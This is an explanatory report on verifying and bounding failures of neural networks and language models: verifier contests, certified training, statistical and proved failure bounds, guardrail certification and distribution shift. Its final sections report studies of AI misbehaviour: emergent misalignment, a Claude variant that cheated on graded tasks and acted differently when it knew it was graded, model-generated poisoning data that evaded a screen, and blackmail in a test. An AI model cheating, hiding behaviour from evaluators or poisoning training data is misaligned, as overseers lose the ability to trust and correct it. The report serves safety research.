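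The percentages also depend on how the proposers chose the problems. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision-transformer benchmarks, they removed cases that basic CROWN could prove, so the shares for ordinary photographs would be higher. But safeNLP raises the overall figure, because it supplies nearly a third of all the problems and its networks have only about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants).

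The SuperSimple entry gives a rough idea of how much branch-and-bound adds. It searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, but it never splits a case. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below the winner's total, but only 544 proofs compared with the winner's 1,982. Part of the gap may be because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

### Why parameter counts mislead

The largest network in the contest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in its benchmark. The two vision transformers from the CIFAR-10 example of local robustness have at most 76,000 parameters, but the same tool settled only 123 of their 200 problems.

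The input set explains part of this. The VGG-16 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. If only a few pixels can change, many nodes remain stable and the bounds stay tight. The time limit also matters. It averaged 20 minutes per problem for VGG-16 and 100 seconds for the transformers. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved all of its problems.

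Transformers are also harder to bound than other networks of the same size. Their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, then apply further non-linear functions. The verifier must approximate each of these steps, whereas a stable ReLU node needs no approximation. The benchmark's transformers had only two or three layers, and one of the usual operations was replaced with a simpler one. Even so, many problems remained unsolved, with input changes of only 1/255 and networks that were about 60 per cent accurate. The language models behind chatbots also use attention, but have far more layers and parameters.

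The tool ACT reported proving all 200 transformer properties and received full marks. This result is hard to trust because the benchmark's designers had removed problems with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. The organisers also penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks.

For these reasons, verifying one network with 138 million parameters is little evidence that a different network of that size can be verified. A useful report of a proof would give the parameter count, the type of network, the input set, the time limit and the network's ordinary accuracy.

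### Spreading the work over several GPUs

Bound propagation needs a lot of memory because the verifier stores both the weights and the numbers that describe its lines. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to split this memory load between two GPUs.

Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the matrices of the linear bounds across GPUs. For a network with one very wide hidden layer, this cut the peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. However, to limit communication between the GPUs, the program used interval bounds for some internal nodes. This barely changed the final bounds for networks with two layers, but it loosened them by up to 5.6 for four layers and up to 792 for six. Although the bounds remained sound, bounds that loose would rarely prove anything useful.

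Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights. The GPUs assemble each layer's full weights just before they need them and discard them afterwards. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds were bit-for-bit identical. Peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks, but only when the verifier did no splitting.

During branch-and-bound, the α slopes take up most of the memory because each case has its own set. One six-layer network had only 1.5 megabytes of weights, but its slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes when the verifier handled 4,096 cases at once. Dividing the weights saved no memory for that network, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose dividing the slopes next. That would allow larger networks or more simultaneous cases, but it would not reduce the number of cases needed to verify a hard property.

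### Training networks to be verifiable

A developer can also train the network to make proofs easier, which fits safety by design. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on each example. Certified training computes bounds on the network's output over a small box of inputs around each example, and reduces the worst error those bounds allow. This favours weights for which the bounds are tight.

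Training this way lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained with current methods of this kind, and the table shows three of them. "Correct and proved" is the share of test photographs that the network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved local robustness. "Unsettled" is the share for which α,β-CROWN had no answer after 1,000 seconds.

| Photographs and distance | Correct | Correct and proved | Unsettled |
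|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary training can produce networks that correctly label more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs. Protection against changes of 2/255 therefore lowers accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and protection against 8/255 lowers it by nearly 40. A network that mislabels four photographs in ten would be unsafe in most uses, even if its answers are robust.

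Long verification times can also make a network look less robust than it is. A wider version of the first network labelled 85.4 per cent of the photographs correctly, but the verifier proved robustness for only 60.3 per cent and left 14.3 per cent unsettled. If all the unsettled properties were true, the wider network would be robust on 74.6 per cent, more than the narrower one could reach. A standard that counts only proofs would favour the narrower network, although the wider one might be both more accurate and more robust.

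### When a "proved" result is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. On an ordinary contest problem, the organisers notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some of SoundnessBench's 60 problems therefore have violating inputs hidden where standard search methods have trouble finding them. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received eight penalties on this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN received one. Vibecheck received none on this benchmark or any other in the main part of the contest.

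The penalties are only a rough measure of soundness, because they include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. One new tool received 955 penalties, and its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that prepared them for submission.

A verifier can also do well in a contest without being sound. SobolBox uses sampling and optimisation to search for the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as true if none of the outputs it finds violates it. Its developer acknowledges that such results are unsound, but it received credit for 204 "proofs" and was penalised for only two answers. A standard therefore shouldn't accept a verifier on its contest results alone.

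Requiring a checkable record of each proof would be safer. For branch-and-bound, the record could list the cases and the slopes α and multipliers β that settled each one. Any permitted α and β give a sound bound, so a checker could recompute the bounds and confirm that the cases cover the whole input set without repeating the search, although the list could be very long. The contest organisers name such proofs as a long-term goal but do not yet require them.

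A property proved for exact real numbers can still fail on hardware that rounds. Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance in the specification, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another found a violation of only the relaxed one. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the original conditions exactly. If its output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers don't treat the result as evidence against another tool's proof.

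The most direct solution is to verify the program that will actually run, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network C code, from single functions to whole networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools solved 11 per cent of the problems correctly and gave wrong answers on about 3 per cent. For now, tools that account for rounding handle much smaller networks than those that assume exact arithmetic.

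A developer can also leave a safety margin. Suppose rounding on the target hardware can change an output by at most 0.001, whatever the order of operations. A proof that the exact network satisfies f(x) ≤ 1.499 then guarantees f(x) ≤ 1.5 on that hardware, provided the verifier's own rounding is also accounted for. This would work against deliberately deceptive networks like those Szász and colleagues built. A valid limit on the rounding error would have to be at least as large as the change in behaviour that rounding causes, so these networks would fail the stricter property.

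## Bounding how often a model fails

Bound propagation is not yet practical for the language models behind chatbots, because their many attention layers make the bounds too loose. Checking every possible prompt is also impractical. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a current model can have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. That allows about 6 × 10⁵¹ different ten-token prompts. A computer checking a billion prompts per second would need about 2 × 10³⁵ years.

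A black-box checker sees only the model's answers. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound checker of this kind may have to try every input, because a model that has behaved well on every prompt so far can still fail on the next. Choosing tests more cleverly does not solve this problem, but testers can still put an upper bound on how often the model fails.

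### No failures in n trials

Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from some distribution and the model fails on none of them. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n:

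- 3,000 clean trials support a limit of 0.1 per cent
- 3 million support a limit of one in a million
- 3 billion support a limit of one in a billion, a rate that some industrial standards aim for

If some trials fail, the tester can still calculate a limit on the failure rate with a standard method, the Clopper-Pearson interval. One failure in 3,000 trials, for example, gives an upper limit of about 0.16 per cent. The trials must be independent. Rewording 30 questions a hundred times each produces 3,000 prompts, but they are much weaker evidence than 3,000 separate draws.

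The 95 per cent describes how reliable the test is. A model with a failure rate of 3/n or more will pass at most about 5 per cent of the time, but a developer who can repeat the test gives such a model more chances to pass. A model that fails on 0.1 per cent of prompts has a 5 per cent chance of passing one test with 3,000 prompts, and a slightly better than even chance of passing at least one of 14 such tests. A standard would therefore have to require developers to report every run.

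The same problem arises when a developer tries several versions of a system and keeps one that passes. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which gives an upper limit on the risk from a language model that runs with a guardrail, handles this problem by dividing the permitted chance of error among all the guardrail settings. With 20 settings and a total of 5 per cent, each setting gets 0.25 per cent, and n trials without a failure support a limit of 6/n instead of 3/n. The developer therefore needs only twice as many trials for each setting to reach the same limit while being able to choose among 20.

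### When use differs from the test

Like the limit for the aircraft encounters, the 3/n limit holds only while use resembles the test, and an attacker can make it irrelevant. Suppose a model fails on one prompt in a billion. A test with 3,000 random prompts will almost certainly find no failures, and the resulting limit of 0.1 per cent will be correct. But anyone who finds a failing prompt can send it repeatedly or publish it.

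Attackers can also exploit the randomness in a chatbot's answers. If the chance of a dangerous answer to some prompt is 0.1 per cent, a person who asks 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one. Testers can include known attacks in their distribution, but the limit covers only attacks like those, and attackers will look for others.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a two-step method for networks in vehicles and other safety-critical systems. Engineers first analyse the whole system, partly in simulation, and then the network alone. At both levels they aim to show that P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, meaning that the error rate is at most ε with confidence above 1 − δ. The 3,000 clean trials support such a statement with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05.

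Both steps apply to requirements such as "brake if there is a pedestrian", which depend on what the network detects. One average error rate for the network is enough if its mistakes are unrelated to other failures. But if they share a cause, such as rain that both blurs the camera image and lengthens the braking distance, engineers need an error rate for the current input.

Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a network can be reliable enough by itself, so they add a runtime monitor, a program that checks each input while the system runs. Engineers build the monitor by recording the network's internal values for inputs with known answers, grouping similar values and drawing a box around each group. The monitor accepts a decision if the new input's values fall in a box where the network was right, and rejects it if the box contains mistakes.

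Bounding how often a model fails requires a limit on the error rate inside each box and a limit on how often new inputs fall outside all of them. If 3,000 new inputs land in a box and the network gets them all right, its error rate there is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The inputs have to be new because the old ones determined the box's boundaries. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two limits to future work, so the method is still a plan. A monitor may catch unfamiliar inputs that an average error rate would miss, but an attacker can still search a box with a low error rate for an input the network gets wrong.

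### Randomised smoothing

If an attacker can change an input only slightly, sampling can give a guarantee that covers every possible change. Randomised smoothing does this by replacing a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To classify an input x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Let p be the probability that f gives this answer to a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above one half, g gives the same answer for every input within this Euclidean distance of x:

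R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

Moving x by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the probability of the answer can change. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the movement separates this answer from the others, and the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This is still above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The argument doesn't depend on how f works, so f can be any size.

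Suppose a photograph of a ship has pixel values between 0 and 1, and f labels all 1,000 copies with added noise of σ = 0.5 as "ship". By the 3/n rule, p is at least 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, the radius is R = 0.5 × 2.75 ≈ 1.37. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, this radius covers every change of up to 6/255 in each value. The verifiers in the 2026 contest had difficulty with changes of 1/255 on some much smaller networks.

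However, the guarantee applies to g, not f, so the deployed system has to run f many times for each input. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the radius, and even 100,000 copies that all agree would raise R only to about 2. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) identifies estimating p as the main practical difficulty. Heavy noise also hides details that the classifier needs, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several results that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness for smoothed classifiers.

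Researchers have adapted smoothing to language models by changing tokens or their embeddings, but the distance between two texts does not reliably reflect how much their meanings differ. The sentence boxes in safeNLP have the same problem.

### Estimating rare failures

A tester can also apply the 3/n rule to a single prompt by drawing many answers to it. If none of 500 answers is harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is still 0.6 per cent. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the tester has a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful answer among the 500.

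Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers from fewer samples. They alter the model's internal values to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from this version and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer half the time and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give it, the estimate for the original is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. They report that they can estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples.

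The result is an estimate, not a proved limit. The original model may give a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives. A sample of 500 could then easily contain no such answers, and the estimate would be too low without any sign of the error.

### Proved bounds for one prompt

A program with access to the model itself can calculate the probability of an answer instead of estimating it from samples. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to prove upper and lower bounds on the chance that the answer to a given prompt is acceptable.

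The BEAVER paper illustrates its method with an example in which a user asks a toy model for a command to list files. An answer is unacceptable if it contains a command that deletes files or changes permissions, or if it refers to the password file. BEAVER starts with all possible first words and always extends the most probable unfinished answer. After eight runs of the model, it has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.58 and an unacceptable one with a probability of 0.09. The remaining 0.33 belongs to answers that BEAVER has not finished or checked, so the chance of an acceptable answer must be between 0.58 and 0.91.

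BEAVER stops when each remaining answer or partial answer has a probability no higher than a chosen tolerance, which is 0.08 in this example. The tolerance applies to each one separately, so their total probability can still be large. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no method extending one partial answer at a time can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs.

They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on prompts that combined a request with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. They called a prompt risky if the chance of an unacceptable answer was above 10 per cent, and safe otherwise. For each task, the table shows how many of the 300 prompts BEAVER proved risky, proved safe and left unsettled, in that order.

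| Model | Leaked email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

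Each prompt took about two minutes for code and toxic text, and a few seconds for email addresses. A verifier that only sampled complete answers found far fewer risky prompts in the toxicity task, because it had to generate every answer in full and repeated answers gave it no new information.

BEAVER is much better at showing that a model fails often than at showing that it fails rarely. A 10 per cent chance of an unacceptable answer would be far too high for most safety standards, but proving a limit of 0.1 per cent would require the unsettled answers to have a total probability below 0.001. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 increased the average number of runs per prompt from 82 to about 4,070 but reduced the average unsettled probability only from 0.27 to 0.18.

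A model's failure rate is easier to bound when its answers are less random. When Wadhwa and colleagues limited Qwen3-4B to its more probable tokens and made it favour the most likely ones, the unsettled probability fell to about 0.04 for toxic text and 0.01 for code. If the model always chooses the most probable token, each prompt has only one answer, so no probability is left unsettled. But each proof holds only for the sampling settings that the verifier used, so a standard would have to require the same settings in the deployed product.

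Length is another obstacle, because the number of partial answers to check grows with it. The answers in these tests had at most 16 or 32 tokens. Many models also write out their reasoning before answering. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled this reasoning and then bounded only the final answer. In the coding task, when the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for another. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line.

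Each of BEAVER's proofs covers one prompt. To extend the results to a larger set, Wadhwa and colleagues treated the 300 prompts as a random sample of that set and calculated Clopper-Pearson intervals. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 42 per cent of the email prompts in the full set are risky for every model. The method can also support a weak claim of safety. The 142 toxicity prompts proved safe for Qwen3-4B imply that at least about 41 per cent of that set is safe. These bounds do not apply to prompts from outside the set.

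A separate program, which Wadhwa and colleagues call an oracle, decides which answers are unacceptable. For email addresses it looks for any of 3,294 known addresses, for code it applies a set of detection rules, and for toxic text it uses another neural network. If that network misses an insult, the insult counts as acceptable in the proof. The proofs also depend on the probabilities the hardware computes, which varied slightly between runs, enough to change the result for three to six prompts out of 300.

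Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same tree of possible answers but look for harmful ones. They compare the model's internal values for harmful and harmless answers, and use the difference to decide which partial answers to extend. The total probability of the harmful answers they find is a proved lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer. If the search misses some harmful answers, the bound is less useful but still true, because the total only gets smaller.

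The tests covered Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, using individual prompts that asked for dangerous or illegal help. For one prompt to the 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave a range of 0 to 5.2 per cent for the chance of one. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, the search gave a proven lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷. The true chance could therefore be anywhere in a range spanning five orders of magnitude.

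Such a bound can prove that a model exceeds a permitted failure rate, but not that it stays below one. A standard should not demand a failure rate of exactly zero from a model that can choose any token, because almost any answer then has some tiny probability. The guarantee again covers one prompt, and an oracle decides what is harmful. In several experiments the oracle was a short list of words, and one answer counted as harmful because it named a widely used networking package, even though it also warned that the activity was illegal.

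Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and gave it the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. For Gemma-3-12B on toxic text, their version proved 20 prompts risky, while BEAVER proved 47. But the comparison used the 10 per cent threshold, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer failures.

### Guardrail classifiers

Many chatbots rely on a guardrail classifier, a separate model that screens text for harmful content. The classifier is a more promising target for proof than the chatbot because it returns a single score instead of a long answer. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three such classifiers from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each, a large transformer turns the text into a list of numbers, and a final layer computes a score from their weighted sum. The classifier labels text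 as harmful if its score is above a threshold.

Kezins and colleagues verified only the final layer. They ran 10,000 prompts from a dataset of toxic text through each transformer, drew boxes around the resulting points, and checked whether every point in a box scores above the threshold. The score comes from a single weighted sum, so interval arithmetic gives the exact lowest score in each box.

Every set of boxes contained points that the classifier would wrongly let through. Some of the original toxic prompts already had scores as low as 0.002, so running the classifier on them would have revealed the problem without any proof. Even a successful proof for the Llama-based classifier would have covered little, because its single box contained only 23 per cent of new toxic prompts. As with safeNLP, nobody can turn a bad point back into text, so the developer can't use the method to find out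 which prompts to fix.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted Gaussian distributions to the points and calculated the share of each distribution that scores above the threshold. The share was 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its share to 100 per cent, but the classifier then blocked 59 of 100 harmless test prompts.

These percentages are exact for the fitted distributions, but real prompts can follow a different one. The Llama-based classifier caught all 100 toxic prompts in its test set. On a fresh random sample, the same result would put an upper bound of about 3 per cent on its miss rate, far below the 20 per cent that the fitted distribution implies. But Kezins and colleagues chose the threshold using those 100 prompts, so a tester would need new ones to make this claim.

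The guarantee therefore covers a region of the classifier's internal values, not a defined set of prompts. The people who labelled the dataset decided what counts as harmful, and the proof does not cover types of harm missing from the dataset.

### Every prompt up to a given length

Agarwal and colleagues aim more ambitiously to reason about all texts at once. They propose replacing the language model with a weighted automaton, a simple machine with a finite number of states that reads one token at a time and multiplies by a weight at each step. Computer scientists already have methods for proving properties of such machines over every possible input.

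The automaton is built from a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output for the two joined together. If every row is a combination of the same r rows, an automaton with r states can reproduce the table exactly. Otherwise, an automaton of that size can only approximate it, and Agarwal and colleagues bound the error. Texts longer than the chosen limit add at most twice their total probability to the error.

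The table would be far too large for a real model. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, it would have more than 10²⁰ entries. The construction also covers only one attention layer, and Agarwal and colleagues have not run it on a real language model.

They also propose a statistical test of whether a model's outputs are close enough to those of a known automaton. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the length of the text. As stated, the test must accept every difference below a threshold and reject every difference above it, which no fixed number of samples can do reliably. A workable version would have to leave a range around the threshold undecided.

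If someone solved these problems, the guarantee could cover every prompt up to the chosen length. Whoever writes the specification would decide which texts are unsafe, but would have to express that decision as a rule the automaton methods can process. This is easy for a list of forbidden strings but not for harm in general.

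## Judging behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Almost every input to a deployed model is new, but some are much less familiar than others. A network trained on summer photographs of Spanish roads will receive images of new cars and pedestrians in similar conditions. These images come from the same probability distribution as the training data, and a developer can prove a limit on the error rate for them. The network may also receive images of snowy roads, which come from a different distribution. The developer can't prove such a limit for these images without assuming something about how the two distributions are related.

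### New inputs from the same source

A model usually does better on its training examples than on new ones, because training partly fits chance patterns in the sample. A compression bound limits this gap for models with a short description. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong and the n training examples are independent draws from the source.

Take first a model that the developer chose before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that its error rate on the examples is more than t below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nt²). Training breaks the condition, because it selects a model that does well on those very examples, perhaps partly by luck. The argument therefore has to cover every model that training could have selected. K bits can describe at most 2ᴷ models, so the chance that the gap exceeds t for any of them is at most 2ᴷ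 × e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For K = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, K ln 2 is about 693,000 and ln(1/δ) is only about 3, so the length of the description affects the bound far more than the confidence level does. With 100 million examples, the square root is about 0.06, so a model with a training error of 2 per cent has a true error of at most about 8 per cent. With one million examples, the square root is about 0.59, which makes the bound useless for yes-or-no questions because random guessing is wrong only half the time. A million bits can store the answers to a million such questions, so this model could have memorised its training examples.

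Before seeing the data, the developer must commit to a code that translates bits into models. Otherwise anyone could give the trained model a one-bit description afterwards.

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") generalise this argument. The developer chooses a distribution P over possible models, and training then produces another distribution Q. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses a version in which the square root becomes √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n), where KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. If Q puts all its weight on one model to which P gave probability 2⁻ᴷ, KL(Q‖P) is K ln 2, as before.

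A developer who can spare some labelled examples can take the simpler route of holding them out of training and testing the model on them. The model then counts as fixed in advance, so K drops out of the formula. With 10,000 held-out examples, the gap is at most about 0.012 for a model of any size. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data. A standard should therefore normally prefer a held-out test, and accept a compression bound where labelled examples are too scarce to set aside.

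### Bounds for language models

Language models have very long descriptions. The words in a document depend on each other, so only whole documents count as independent examples. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, note that modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. As a result, bounds on their error were vacuous for years, meaning they guaranteed no better performance than random guessing.

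Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first informative bounds in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They trained models that differ from a random starting point by a small set of adjustable numbers, and counted only the bits needed to store those numbers. They proved that one such model with 124 million parameters picks the wrong next token at most 96.4 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for random guessing. However, this model often wrote ungrammatical text, and the bound for an ordinary model of the same size was 100 per cent.

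A year later, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counted individual tokens instead of documents, using an inequality that allows each token to depend on the previous ones. This raised n to 1.2 trillion, enough to cover Meta's Llama 2 models with their weights rounded to about two bits each. The limit on the share of wrong next tokens was 47.5 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 58.3 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model has a worse limit because its description is ten times longer. At 140 billion bits, the square root alone is about 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the smaller model. These limits apply only to new tokens that follow contexts already in the dataset, and most of a chatbot's contexts are new.

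Finzi and colleagues showed that the bounds can improve as models grow, provided the training data grows in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Larger models lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded, and their losses vary less from token to token. In a typical case, the training loss is about 2 nats per token, which means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 14 per cent, on a geometric average. The bound allows the loss on new tokens to be up to 1.8 nats higher, which would lower that probability to about 2 per cent, still about a thousand times the probability from random guessing.

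In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bound a quantity closer to what a user cares about, the accuracy of models that practise on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They first train a strong model without restrictions, then teach its skills to a copy of the base model in which only a handful of numbers may change. The bound depends only on the description of this final copy, so the unrestricted training does not weaken it. The copies kept 84 to 97 per cent of the strong model's accuracy, and the proved minimum was within 6 to 11 per cent of the measured accuracy.

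*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies the idea to safety judges, which are guardrail classifiers that screen another model's answers. Lamb and colleagues start from an existing guardrail model and count only the bits that describe its fine-tuning. In one setting for an 8-billion-parameter guardrail, making all layers share a single scaling factor cut the description from 576 bits to 80. With 10,000 labelled examples, this would reduce the amount the formula above adds to the training error from 0.14 to 0.05. The paper itself uses a tighter formula.

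Such a certificate holds only under two conditions, which an assessor should check. The guardrail must not have been trained on the certification examples, a risk when they come from public benchmarks. The chatbot it supervises must also keep the same weights, sampling settings, system prompt and mix of user prompts, so a developer who updates the chatbot has to compute a new certificate for the guardrail.

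Compression bounds normally cover only the compressed model, but Bazinet and colleagues found a way to certify an unmodified one. They train a simpler surrogate, prove a bound for it, and measure how often the two models disagree on fresh inputs. If the surrogate is wrong at most 8 per cent of the time and the models disagree at most 5 per cent of the time, the original is wrong at most 13 per cent of the time. The disagreement test needs no labels, which makes the extra data easier to collect. They tried this on image classifiers and on language models that classify product reviews.

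### Prediction error and harm

A limit on next-token error has little to do with safety, because the error is low when a model accurately predicts the text of a bomb-making manual and rises when it chooses a harmless synonym. Task accuracy is more informative, but a program can pass all its tests and still contain a security hole.

The error rate of a safety judge comes closest to measuring harm, but it can mislead when harmful answers are rare. If 2 per cent of a chatbot's answers are harmful, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of only 2 per cent, even though it misses every harmful answer. A standard should therefore set a separate limit on the share of harmful answers the judge misses, measured on a sample of harmful answers alone.

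### Inputs from a different source

No calculation from the training data alone can limit a network's error on data from a different source. Two possible worlds could have identical summer training photographs and correct labels, while the network's answers on winter photographs are all right in one world and all wrong in the other. The training data, the network and its training error are the same in both worlds, so any method that calculates a limit from them must give the same limit in both, and only a limit of 100 per cent would be correct in the second.

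An assumption that links the sources can rule out the second world. Two simple ones work if the correct answer to each input stays the same:

- If no set of inputs is more than c times as likely in the new source as in the old, the new error rate is at most c times the old one.
- If the two sources never differ by more than d in the probability of any set of inputs, the error rate rises by at most d.

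Suppose the network has an error rate of 0.1 per cent and no kind of photograph becomes more than 20 times as common in winter (c = 20). The winter error rate is then at most 2 per cent. If the training source contains no snow, however, no value of c is large enough. The second assumption still gives a limit, but d is at least 0.3 if snow appears in 30 per cent of winter photographs.

The alternative is to collect labelled data from the new source. Zhu and colleagues point out that if the developer chose the model without using this data, the bound no longer depends on the description length, as with any held-out test. With 1,500 labelled winter photographs, the true winter error would exceed the measured one by at most about 3 percentage points. This works only for sources the developer has thought of and can sample.

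### Goal misgeneralisation

Suppose a program learning a video game is rewarded for reaching a coin, which is at the right-hand end of every training level. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" both fit this training. On a level with the coin in the middle, a program that learned to run to the right will clear every obstacle, run past the coin and stop at the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent on unfamiliar inputs but pursues a different goal from the one its developer intended.

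A compression bound cannot distinguish between the two rules, because both have short descriptions and make no errors in training. Moving the coin in a test would distinguish between them, but someone has to think of doing that. The fault is also harder to notice because the program's play looks skilful until the two goals conflict.

Language models trained on narrow data can show a similar ambiguity. Researchers who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports this "emergent misalignment" under many other training conditions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training data also allow a narrow solution, in which the model misbehaves only on the kind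 of task it was trained on, but that training needs an extra penalty to reach it. The general solution fits the data better and is more stable when the model's weights change slightly.

In another case, the misbehaviour spread less widely but was harder to find. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model then cheated on other graded tasks. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet until the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. Ordinary safety questions would have missed this, so testers should repeat them under conditions that resemble each stage of training.

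### Training data that passes inspection

Developers also screen training data for harmful content, but the results do not reliably predict how a model will behave. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to produce fine-tuning examples that would pass an automated screen but still make a small research model misaligned. The screen was similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against it. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The setup deliberately favoured the attacker, and real developers use other defences as well. The result is evidence that a determined attacker with access to the screen could beat it, but we can infer little from it about how often such data occurs by accident.

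Filtering can also fail without an attacker. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied two unwanted behaviours in Google's Gemini: confusion about dates, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They traced both largely to the "teacher" model that had written the training answers. Having a different teacher answer certain small sets of prompts removed the behaviours, but deleting the same prompts did not. Engels and Nanda do not yet know which features of the remaining data transmit the behaviours.

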